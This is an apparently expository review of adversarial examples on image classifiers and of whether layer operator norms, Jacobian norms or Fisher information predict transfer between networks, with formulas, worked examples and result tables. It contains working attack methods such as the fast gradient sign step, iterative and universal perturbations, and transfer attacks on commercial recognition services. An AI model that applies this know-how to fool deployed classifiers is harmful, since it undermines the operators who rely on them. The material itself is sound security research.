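# Operator norms of layers as a predictor of adversarial transferability between neural networks

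## Adversarial examples, transfer and operator norms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly until an attacker alters its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one neural network also fools another, which the attacker may never have had access to. The attacker crafts the example on a surrogate network and then tries it on a target network. Transfer matters for security because a company that keeps its model secret can still be open to attacks built on a freely downloadable substitute.

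Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large share of their adversarial examples also fooled networks trained from scratch with a different number of layers, different regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) or different starting weights. Many also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. Attempts to predict when this happens have drawn in particular on the operator norms of a network's layers, which measure how much each layer can stretch a small change in its input, and on the geometry of the network's internal representations, the activations it produces for an input at a given layer.

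### Following the loss gradient

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which typically multiplies by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which direction to change it in. For an image, each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases.

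The attacker also works within a size limit, usually written ε. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value. An L2 limit caps the ordinary Euclidean length of all the changes taken together. If the loss is nearly a straight-line function of the input, the best attack under an L∞ limit moves every pixel value by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method:

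x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

They explained with arithmetic why such small changes suffice. If a unit multiplies n inputs by n weights of average magnitude m and adds up the products, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by εmn. The limit ε stays the same for larger images, but the change in the total grows in proportion to n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels already has 150,528 values.

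A single-step attack uses the gradient at the original image. The iterative version takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping the result back inside the limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred attacks and ran them under common settings that are fairly representative of current practice: 1,000 images in the style of the ImageNet photograph collection, an L∞ limit of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The figures below are the percentages of examples crafted on the convolutional network ResNet-50 that each network misclassified. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT is a vision transformer with a quite different architecture.

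| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Increasing the number of attack steps from one to ten doubles the success rate on the surrogate but cuts it by a third on VGG-16. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the many small steps exploit features of the surrogate's loss that other networks lack. Momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, recovers some of the lost transfer. The best attack in the benchmark averages over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, and its examples from the same ResNet-50 succeed 98.8% of the time on VGG-16 and 90.6% on ViT. Since the rate from ResNet-50 to ViT can be 7.5% or 90.6% depending on the attack, a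 predictor computed from the two networks alone can only be tested with the attack held constant.

### Counting what transfers

The transfer rate is the share of examples crafted on the surrogate that fool the target. Studies differ in what they count as fooling and in which examples they include in the denominator.

Wang and colleagues divide the number of examples that the target misclassifies by the number of all examples, including images that the target already misclassified before they were altered. Suppose a target misclassifies 20% of the clean images, and the attack flips a quarter of the remaining 80% while the original mistakes stay mistakes. Their formula gives a rate of 40%, while counting only the images the target first got right gives 25%. The benchmark seems to include a case of this. One target had gone through adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make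 a model resist them, and its rates under the three attacks in the table are 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. One would expect such similar rates if most of the misclassifications were ordinary errors.

The attacker's goal matters as much. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives a wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. In the same benchmark, an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image reaches 96.8% on VGG-16 when untargeted and 27.2% when targeted. On ViT it falls from 54.3% to 4.4%, although the targeted runs had 300 steps instead of ten. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, counted only targeted successes between image classifiers that differed only in the random seed of their training. An image that the target network mistook for some third class was therefore a failure,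 though it would have been a success for the benchmark's untargeted attacks.

The perturbation size allowed also varies between studies. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) allowed changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, and acknowledged that this left some mild noise visible. They attacked commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack. These services return several labels from their own vocabularies, so Mao and colleagues had to decide by hand which labels matched the original class and how confident a label had to be to count. They set the confidence cut-off at 50% for Google and Amazon and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. Averaged over the ResNet surrogates, the misclassification rates were 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba, but Mao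 and colleagues warned against reading these as a ranking of the services.

The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) widens the term further to include transfer between tasks and between training datasets, and it accepts the drop in the target's performance, compared with the surrogate's, as an alternative measure. Smaller differences in setup also make studies hard to compare. Wang and colleagues point out that the current downloadable weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones, and that some studies test altered images in floating-point form without saving them as ordinary image files. They also found that some newer attacks do worse than an older one under equal conditions. Two of them average 36.3% and 39.9% over all the benchmark's networks, against 52.7% for the older method. Rates can be compared with some confidence within one study, but mostly not between studies.

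Transfer between two networks also depends on which one the adversarial examples are crafted on. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST handwritten digits, one normally and one with adversarial training. Examples crafted on the normally trained network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%. In the reverse direction, the error rate was 40.9%. A symmetric similarity score cannot explain such a gap by itself.

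### Operator norms, singular vectors and the Jacobian

Take a matrix W and a vector v, and compare the length of Wv with the length of v. The ratio depends on which way v points. The operator norm of W is the largest ratio that any direction can achieve:

‖W‖ = max ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖, over all v other than zero

When inputs and outputs are both measured by Euclidean length, the operator norm is the spectral norm. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by its own factor. These input directions are the (right) singular vectors, and the factors are the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, and the corresponding top singular vector is the input direction that the matrix stretches most.

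The operator norm depends on how length is measured, and the differences can be large. A single row of 10,000 weights, all equal to 1, has a spectral norm of 100, because a step of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over the inputs moves each input by 0.01 and the output by 100. If each input can instead move by up to 1, the output can move by 10,000. In the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, εmn is ε times an L∞ operator norm of this kind.

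A whole network is not a matrix, but close to any one input it behaves approximately like one. That matrix is the Jacobian, J. Its entries are the derivatives of each output with respect to each input value, and for a small change δ

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where f is the network. The same definition works for the first few layers alone, with their activations as the outputs. The operator norm of J is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a very small change at that input. A layer's weight matrix is the same for every image, whereas the Jacobian generally changes from one image to the next.

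Two matrices can have the same operator norm but respond differently to the same perturbation. Let A = diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, and let B = diag(1, 3), which does the reverse. Both have operator norm 3. The top singular vector of A is (1, 0), so an attacker who has only A will step in that direction. A step of 0.1 moves A's output by 0.3 and B's by 0.1. The table includes two more targets for the same step.

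| Target | Operator norm | Movement of the output |
|---|---|---|
| A = diag(3, 1) | 3 | 0.3 |
| B = diag(1, 3) | 3 | 0.1 |
| diag(2, 6) | 6 | 0.2 |
| diag(2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The matrix with the smallest norm moves its output more than the one with the largest, because it stretches most in the direction the attacker chose. A larger norm can make up for a poor direction, but B's norm would have to triple, as in diag(3, 9), for its output to move as far as A's.

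### The norm of a perturbation is something else

Researchers in this field also use "norm" for the size of the perturbation that an attacker adds to the image. An operator norm is a property of the network rather than the input, so evidence about one kind of norm is not evidence about the other.

Mao and colleagues found that, across their attacks on the commercial services, the L2 norm of the perturbation had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate, while the L∞ norm reached 0.41 at most. The two norms had a correlation of 0.51 with each other. After Mao and colleagues removed the part of the L∞ norm that the L2 norm accounts for, the remainder had a correlation of between −0.04 and −0.07 with the misclassification rate.

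In a follow-up experiment, they drew random perturbations for each image, moving every pixel value up or down by exactly 0.1, and stopped at the first one that fooled the surrogate or after 1,000 tries. Such a perturbation has the largest L2 norm that an L∞ limit of 0.1 permits. Although the method used no gradients, the misclassification rates were 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, higher than many gradient-based attacks achieved under the same limit. Some of these errors may occur because the target models tolerate noise poorly, since changes of that size are faintly visible and the surrogate was used only to choose among random draws. Either way, the result concerns the size of the perturbation and does not show how much any layer of either network amplifies it.

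### A first-order formula for transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that puts the size of the perturbation, the sensitivity of the target and the shared direction in one line. They define the transferability of an example as the loss that the target incurs on it. Write g_s for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the image and g_t for the gradient of the target's loss there. For a small change δ, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product δ · g_t. Under an L2 limit of ε, the attacker, who sees only the surrogate, takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient:

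δ = ε g_s / ‖g_s‖

Substituting this step gives the rise in the target's loss:

rise ≈ ε (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = ε ‖g_t‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when the attacker's step would lower the target's loss. An attacker with full access to the target could reach ε‖g_t‖, so the alignment is also the fraction of that maximum which a transferred example achieves. The length of the surrogate's gradient has dropped out, because the attacker rescales the step to length ε whatever the gradient's length was.

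Suppose the two networks are again the diagonal matrices A and B, and each network's loss is the sum of its two outputs. The gradient is then (3, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B. Both have length 3.16, and their cosine is 0.6. A step of length 0.1 along A's gradient raises A's loss by 0.32 and B's by 0.19, which is 60% of what an attacker with access to B could achieve with a step of the same length. Replacing A with 100A makes the surrogate's gradient and operator norm 100 times larger, but a step of length 0.1 still raises B's loss by 0.19.

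Under an L∞ limit, the attacker keeps only the signs of the entries in the surrogate's gradient, so the rise becomes ε sign(g_s) · g_t. Its maximum is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g_t. The magnitude of the surrogate's gradient again has no effect on the rise.

Demontis and colleagues tested the two factors on small models. They trained linear classifiers, support vector machines, random forests and networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to tell handwritten eights from nines, with a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times. The strongly regularised versions had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio between the target's error under transferred examples and its error under direct attack, as the formula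 suggests. Experiments on detecting malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to an app, gave the same main results.

They caution that the size factor, the length of the target's gradient, is comparable only between models trained by the same learning algorithm, which limits any attempt to rank networks by a norm. In the digit experiment, the weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Mao and colleagues later found support for the size factor in a larger network. With a VGG-16 as the target, adversarial examples at which its gradient was longer tended to transfer better, whichever surrogate and attack had produced them. The size factor may also explain part of the asymmetry in the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, since a cosine is the same in both directions but the length of the target's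 gradient is not.

The formula is an approximation that holds for small steps, or for larger ones where the loss has little curvature. It ignores smoothness, meaning how slowly the gradient changes as the input moves. It also predicts a rise in loss, while a transfer rate counts changed answers. A smaller rise changes the target's answer when the image is close to its decision boundary than when the image is far from it. Consistent with this, Mao and colleagues found that images the surrogate misclassified before the attack made better starting points than images it got right.

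Operator norms enter the formula through the target's gradient, which is the transpose of the target's Jacobian multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. Its length therefore cannot exceed the operator norm of the Jacobian times the length of that output gradient. A small operator norm in the target limits the damage that any small step can do, transferred or not, while a large one allows damage but does not guarantee it. The surrogate's operator norms do not appear in the formula, so if they predict transfer, it must be because they correlate with something else, such as the direction of the surrogate's gradient or the smoothness of its loss.

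A norm measures only size, but transfer also requires a direction that both networks share. A norm therefore cannot predict transfer for arbitrary matrices, as A and B show. It can predict transfer between trained networks only if large norms and shared directions tend to occur together in practice.

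## The 2013 analysis of layer norms in AlexNet

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, also contains the first attempt to estimate a deep network's fragility from its layer norms. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify the difference between two inputs. AlexNet is a 2012 ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

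| Layer | Weights | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 × 11 × 11 × 96, stride 4 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 96 × 5 × 5 × 256 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 7 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 384 | 7.5 |
| Convolution 5 | 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4 |

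Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the constant does not change the distance between two vectors, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. For example, 5 and 2 stay 3 apart, while 2 and −1 go from 3 apart to 2. The spectral norm of W therefore bounds how much the whole layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of activations, does not increase distances either, as long as the patches do not overlap.

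For a fully connected layer, W is the weight matrix, and its largest singular value is easy to compute. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and its full matrix is very large. The first convolution's matrix has 150,528 columns, one for each input value. Szegedy and colleagues avoided building this matrix by using a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into spatial frequencies without changing its length. A convolution acts on each frequency separately through a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel, which is 384 by 256 for the third convolution. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. A stride of 4 merges 16 frequencies into one, so the first convolution's small matrices have 48 columns instead of 3.

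A one-dimensional example illustrates the frequency step. A filter with weights (½, ½) averages neighbouring values, so it leaves a constant signal unchanged and reduces one that alternates between +1 and −1 to zero. The filter (½, −½) does the opposite, yet both have a norm of 1.

Since 2.75 is greater than 1, Szegedy and colleagues concluded that instability can begin in the first convolutional layer. They stressed that the figures are upper bounds, so large values do not prove that adversarial examples exist, but sufficiently small ones guarantee that none can appear within a given distance. They therefore suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. They wrote that they were not trying to explain with this analysis why adversarial examples carry over to other networks.

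### The transfer experiments in the same paper

Szegedy and colleagues ran their transfer experiments on small, non-convolutional classifiers of MNIST digits. They published no layer norms for these classifiers and no transfer rates for AlexNet.

In the first experiment, they trained six models on the same images. Three were linear classifiers with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. For each model, they looked for the smallest perturbations that brought its accuracy to zero, then tested the other five models on the altered images. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each of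 three models misclassified. All three made almost no errors on the unaltered images.

| Examples crafted on | Average distortion | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 0.062 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 0.1 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 0.14 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
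| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay produced the examples that transferred best. One possible explanation is that weight decay tends to shrink operator norms and surrogates with small norms are better. Another is that the examples were more distorted, since that classifier was the hardest to fool and its examples needed more than twice the distortion of those from the least regularised one. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The direction of the perturbation also matters, since random noise of 0.3 misled the 100-unit network on 5% of images, while perturbations of 0.065 from the 200-unit network misled it on 20.3%.

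For the second experiment they split the 60,000 training images into halves. Networks A and B trained on the first half, with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units in A and 123 and 456 in B. Network C had the same architecture as A but trained on the second half. With the smallest perturbations that worked on A, about 0.06, B misclassified 26.2% of the altered test images and C only 5.9%, against about 2% of unaltered ones. Szegedy and colleagues then lengthened every perturbation to 0.1 without changing its direction:

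| Examples crafted on | Errors of A (%) | Errors of B (%) | Errors of C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C | 27 | 50 | 100 |

Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. Lengthening the step from A raised C's error rate from 5.9% to 43%, so perturbation size has a large effect when the direction is adversarial. At the same perturbation size, C made about twice as many errors on examples from A as on examples from B. No norm of C can explain this difference, because C is the same network in both cases. In the first-order formula for transfer, the difference must come from the angle between the gradients, although curvature may also contribute at this step size.

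A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues offered what they called the first explanation of transfer between architectures and training sets. They attributed transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, not to the size of the layer norms.

### Why the layer norms multiply, and why the product overshoots

Suppose the first layer can lengthen a difference by at most 2.75 and the second by at most 10. A difference of length 1 then has a length of at most 2.75 after the first layer and at most 27.5 after the second. Continuing to the last layer gives a bound for the network as a whole:

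‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖r‖

The product of the layers' operator norms is a Lipschitz constant for the network, an upper limit on how fast its output can change. For AlexNet's eight layers it is about 793,000, not counting the contrast-normalisation layers, which have their own bound.

The resulting guarantee is very weak. Suppose AlexNet's score for the correct class leads the runner-up by 10. A perturbation of length r changes the gap between two scores by at most √2 · 793,000 · r, so the bound rules out a changed answer only when r is below about 0.000009. The smallest change to one pixel value that an 8-bit image can record has a length of 0.004. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found for AlexNet had an average distortion of 0.0065, which over 150,528 values is a length of about 2.5. This is nearly 300,000 times the length that the bound guarantees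 to be harmless.

One reason for the looseness is that the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Take

W₁ = diag(3, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3)

Suppose W₁ = diag(3, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 3). Both have an operator norm of 3, so the norm of W₂W₁ is at most 9. But W₂W₁ = diag(0.3, 0.3), which shrinks every input to 0.3 times its length, because each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other triples. If W₂ were diag(3, 0.1) instead, W₂W₁ would be diag(9, 0.01) and the bound would be exact. The layer norms are the same in both cases, so we can't use them alone to determine whether a network amplifies some inputs or shrinks all of them.

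ReLU is a second reason the bound can be loose. Suppose there is a ReLU between the two layers in the case where the bound is exact, and the first unit is negative for some input. ReLU sets that unit to zero, and it stays at zero when the input changes slightly. Only the factor of 0.01 on the second coordinate remains. The product of the norms is still 9, because it has to cover every input, including those for which both units are active.

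### The operator norm at the data

For a given input x, the Jacobian of a ReLU network accounts for both effects:

J(x) = W_L Φ_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Φ₁ W₁

Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit active at x and a 0 for every other unit. The norm of J(x) never exceeds the product of the layer norms. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* that one kind of adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the norm of J(x) at the training examples.

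The argument starts from the power method, a standard way to find the top singular vector of a matrix J. It takes a random direction v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular vector by the square of its singular value. With singular values of 3 and 1, the first part grows relative to the second by a factor of 9 per round, or 729 after three rounds. An iterated attack works in much the same way. The forward pass carries the perturbation through J to the output, the backward pass carries an output direction back through the transpose of J, and the clipping step restores the permitted length.

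The theorem makes the correspondence exact under four conditions.

- The perturbation limit ε is so small that no unit switches on or off anywhere within it, which keeps the Jacobian constant.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous one, as in the power method.
- The attack maximises the distance between the network's logits (its raw class scores) on the clean and the perturbed input.
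- The norms that measure the perturbation and the logit distance are each L1, L2 or L∞.

Under the first condition the perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, and the largest possible change is

max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q = ε ‖J(x)‖_{p,q}, over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here p and q denote the norms used for the input and the output. Adding the left side to the training loss is adversarial training, and adding the right side is an operator-norm penalty. When p and q are both 2, the operator norm is the spectral norm. For some other pairs, including L∞ at the input with L2 at the output, computing the norm exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Both procedures may then return a value below the true maximum.

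The third condition excludes the most common form of adversarial training, in which the attack increases the classification loss. That loss sets the output direction to the predicted probabilities minus the correct label, which may not be the direction in which J can move the output furthest.

Roth and colleagues tested how far the connection holds in practice with a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed all the singular vectors of the network's Jacobian up to the last hidden layer at test images and compared them with the perturbations from an iterated attack. The perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. This alignment held for every training method they tried, but not for the singular vectors of a random network. They also argue that a single gradient step is generally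 a poor approximation to the top singular vector, which would explain why training against one-step attacks gives little protection from iterated ones.

The same experiments compared a penalty on the Jacobian norm at the data with a penalty on the layer norms. The Jacobian penalty made networks as robust as adversarial training did, and both methods considerably shrank the singular values of the Jacobian. The penalty on the layer norms, close to what Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013, left the singular values almost unchanged and did little for robustness. Roth and colleagues had set the strength of each penalty so that accuracy on clean images matched that of the adversarially trained network, so a stronger penalty might improve robustness more but reduce accuracy. They explain that a bound over all inputs mostly constrains the network where there are no data. An ideal classifier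 would be flat around each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes, so it would have a huge global norm but a tiny norm at every image.

The theorem also seems to fit adversarially trained networks better than normally trained ones. Around test images, the adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to the perturbation size used in training. The normally trained network did not, and its largest singular value grew as the input moved away from the image. For a normally trained network, the norm at the clean image therefore understates the effect an attack can have a short distance away.

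### The Fisher information metric of 2026

Not every movement of the logits matters to the answer. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every class probability unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, therefore measured how much the probabilities can move. The Fisher information matrix of a classifier at an input x is

F(x) = J(x)ᵀ B J(x), with B = diag(p) − p pᵀ

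where p is the vector of class probabilities. For a small perturbation δ, ½ δᵀF(x)δ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The spectral norm of F(x) thus captures the worst small perturbation. It has a bound that leads back to the 2013 product:

‖F(x)‖ ≤ 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) · ‖J(x)‖² ≤ 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) · ∏ ‖J_i‖²

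Here p_k is the probability of class k and J_i is the Jacobian of layer i. The theorem in the paper's main text omits the factor of 2, but the proof in the appendix includes it. An example with two classes at 50% probability each shows that the factor is needed.

Zhang and colleagues used such bounds to rank four architectures from least to most robust: DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. The bounds do not seem to support that order. If every layer had a norm of 2, their formula would give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for VGG16's sixteen layers and 781,250 for ResNet18's eight residual blocks, which would make ResNet18 less robust than VGG16.

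They then estimated the norm of F directly on CIFAR-10 images for adversarially trained models, and attacked each model with examples crafted on that same model. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses an optimiser to find small perturbations that change the model's answer, and a 20-step gradient attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Model | Mean of ‖F‖ | Mean of 1/‖F‖ | Carlini–Wagner success (%) | Gradient attack success (%) |
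|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

VGG16 was the most robust model on every measure, although the theoretical ranking put it second from the bottom. The mean of ‖F‖ and the mean of its reciprocal summarise the same quantity but order ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 differently. Only the mean reciprocal gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, and neither mean gives the same order as the gradient attack, to which ViT-B-16 was the most vulnerable. The comparison also covers only four models, and a random ordering of four would match a given ranking one time in 24.

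Zhang and colleagues report correlations of 1/‖F‖ with a robustness measure based on an estimated Lipschitz constant, not with the success of attacks. Compared image by image, the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 to 0.88 on MNIST. They computed the Lipschitz estimate from the network's gradient at the same image, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed by construction.

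Other comparisons between ‖F‖ and attack success are also mixed. Adversarial training of a ResNet18 against the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the mean of ‖F‖ by 66% and that attack's success rate by 68%, but the gradient attack still succeeded 86.67% of the time. ResNet18 had a mean ‖F‖ of 5.95 on chest X-rays and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR. Yet the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded less often on the X-rays (37.08%) than on CIFAR-100 (62.07%).

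The factor p_k(1 − p_k) may be part of the problem, because it makes the metric depend on confidence as well as on stretching. For example, doubling all of a network's logits changes neither its predictions nor the set of perturbations that alter them. But with two classes whose logits differ by 5, the doubling reduces ‖F‖ by a factor of about 37, because the squared gradient grows fourfold while p_k(1 − p_k) shrinks almost 150-fold. Differences in confidence could account for some of VGG16's extreme value.

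Roth et al. and Zhang et al. crafted their attacks on the network they were testing, so their results concern a network's vulnerability to attacks made on itself. In the first-order formula for transfer, these results bear only on the length of the target's gradient. The most effective surrogate for a given target depends on gradient alignment, which neither group measured.

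## The 2017 test of perturbations built from hidden-layer singular vectors

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2016 that such patterns exist. Khrulkov and Oseledets built them in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2018, first circulated in 2017) from the directions that a network's hidden layers stretch most. They could then compare how much a layer stretches a perturbation with how often the perturbation changes the network's answer, and try the same perturbation on other networks.

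### One perturbation for many images

Adding a small perturbation δ to an image x changes the output of a network's first few layers by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian of those layers at x. Khrulkov and Oseledets assumed that a perturbation that changes this hidden output enough will usually change the final answer too. Their attack therefore needs neither the correct labels nor the loss.

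They looked for the direction that maximises

‖Jδ‖_q / ‖δ‖_p

The maximising direction is the (p,q)-singular vector of J. The maximum, called the (p,q)-singular value, is the operator norm ‖J‖_{p,q}. Khrulkov and Oseledets set p to infinity because they limited how much each pixel value could change. They set q to 10, which makes the q-norm (the tenth root of the sum of tenth powers) close to the largest change in any single unit.

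The Jacobian of a single image gives a perturbation suited to that image. To get one perturbation for all images, they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images vertically into one matrix and looked for its singular vector. This is the same as maximising the sum of ‖J(x)δ‖_q^q over the 64 images.

A toy example shows how q affects which perturbation is chosen. Suppose the layer has one unit and the input has two pixel values, each of which can change by up to 1. The Jacobian is (3, 2) at the first image and (1, −5) at the second. The perturbation (1, 1) changes the unit by 5 on the first image and 4 on the second, while (1, −1) changes it by 1 and 6. With q = 1, the changes sum to 9 for (1, 1) and 7 for (1, −1), so (1, 1) is chosen, and it disturbs both images. With q = 10, the change of 6 dominates, so (1, −1) is chosen even though it hardly affects the first image.

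The Jacobian of one layer at one image can have 831,744 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 125 billion entries, which makes it impractical to write out. The power method only needs products of the matrix with vectors, which standard deep-learning software can compute without building the matrix. Unlike the version for ordinary singular vectors, the general version raises the size of each hidden unit's change to the power q − 1, keeping the change's sign, before multiplying by the transpose. With q = 10, a unit that changed twice as much as another gets 512 times the weight in that multiplication. Because p is infinite, each round ends by keeping only the signs, so every pixel value becomes +1 or −1. Multiplying the final result by 10 gives the finished perturbation. With a single image, and the loss in place of the hidden layer, the procedure reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

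### Singular values and fooling rates in twelve layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed every perturbation from the same 64 images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, changing each pixel value by 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Their fooling rate is the share of images on which the network's top answer changes, so an image that goes from a wrong answer to the right one also counts as fooled.

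The 2017 paper tabulates four layers in each of three networks. VGG-16 and VGG-19 each have five blocks of convolutions, with a pooling layer at the end of each block, and VGG-19 has three more convolutions.

| Network | Layer | Singular value | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Block 2, pooling | 1,165.74 | 52 |
| VGG-16 | Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200.08 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,146.66 | 50 |
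| VGG-16 | Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,282.64 | 50 |
| VGG-19 | Block 2, pooling | 784.82 | 60 |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, convolution 1 | 1,274.99 | 33 |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, convolution 2 | 1,600.77 | 50 |
| VGG-19 | Block 3, convolution 3 | 3,063.72 | 52 |
| ResNet50 | conv1 (first convolution) | 59.69 | 44 |
| ResNet50 | res3c_branch2a | 19.21 | 35 |
| ResNet50 | bn5a_branch2c | 138.81 | 34 |
| ResNet50 | activation_8 | 15.55 | 34 |

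The method works well as an attack. With 16 images, it reached a fooling rate of 56% for the VGG-19 pooling layer, while the earlier algorithm for universal perturbations needed about 1,000 images for comparable rates. In a later version of the paper, lowering q to 5 raised the rate for that layer to about 63%.

The singular value is a much poorer predictor of which perturbations will fool the network. In both VGG networks, the pooling layer has the smallest of the four singular values and the highest fooling rate. The third convolution of block 3 has a singular value 5.4 times as large in VGG-16 and 3.9 times as large in VGG-19, but its perturbation fooled slightly fewer images. The rank correlation between singular value and fooling rate, which ranges from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), is about −0.3 for VGG-16, −0.2 for VGG-19 and 0.1 for ResNet50.

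Four layers are also too few to show that there is no relationship. Of the 24 possible orderings of four layers, 22 give a rank correlation of at least 0.2, positive or negative, so chance alone could easily produce values this small. The VGG layers are also adjacent, and VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers. If Khrulkov and Oseledets tabulated layers that had done well, that selection would have narrowed the range of fooling rates further.

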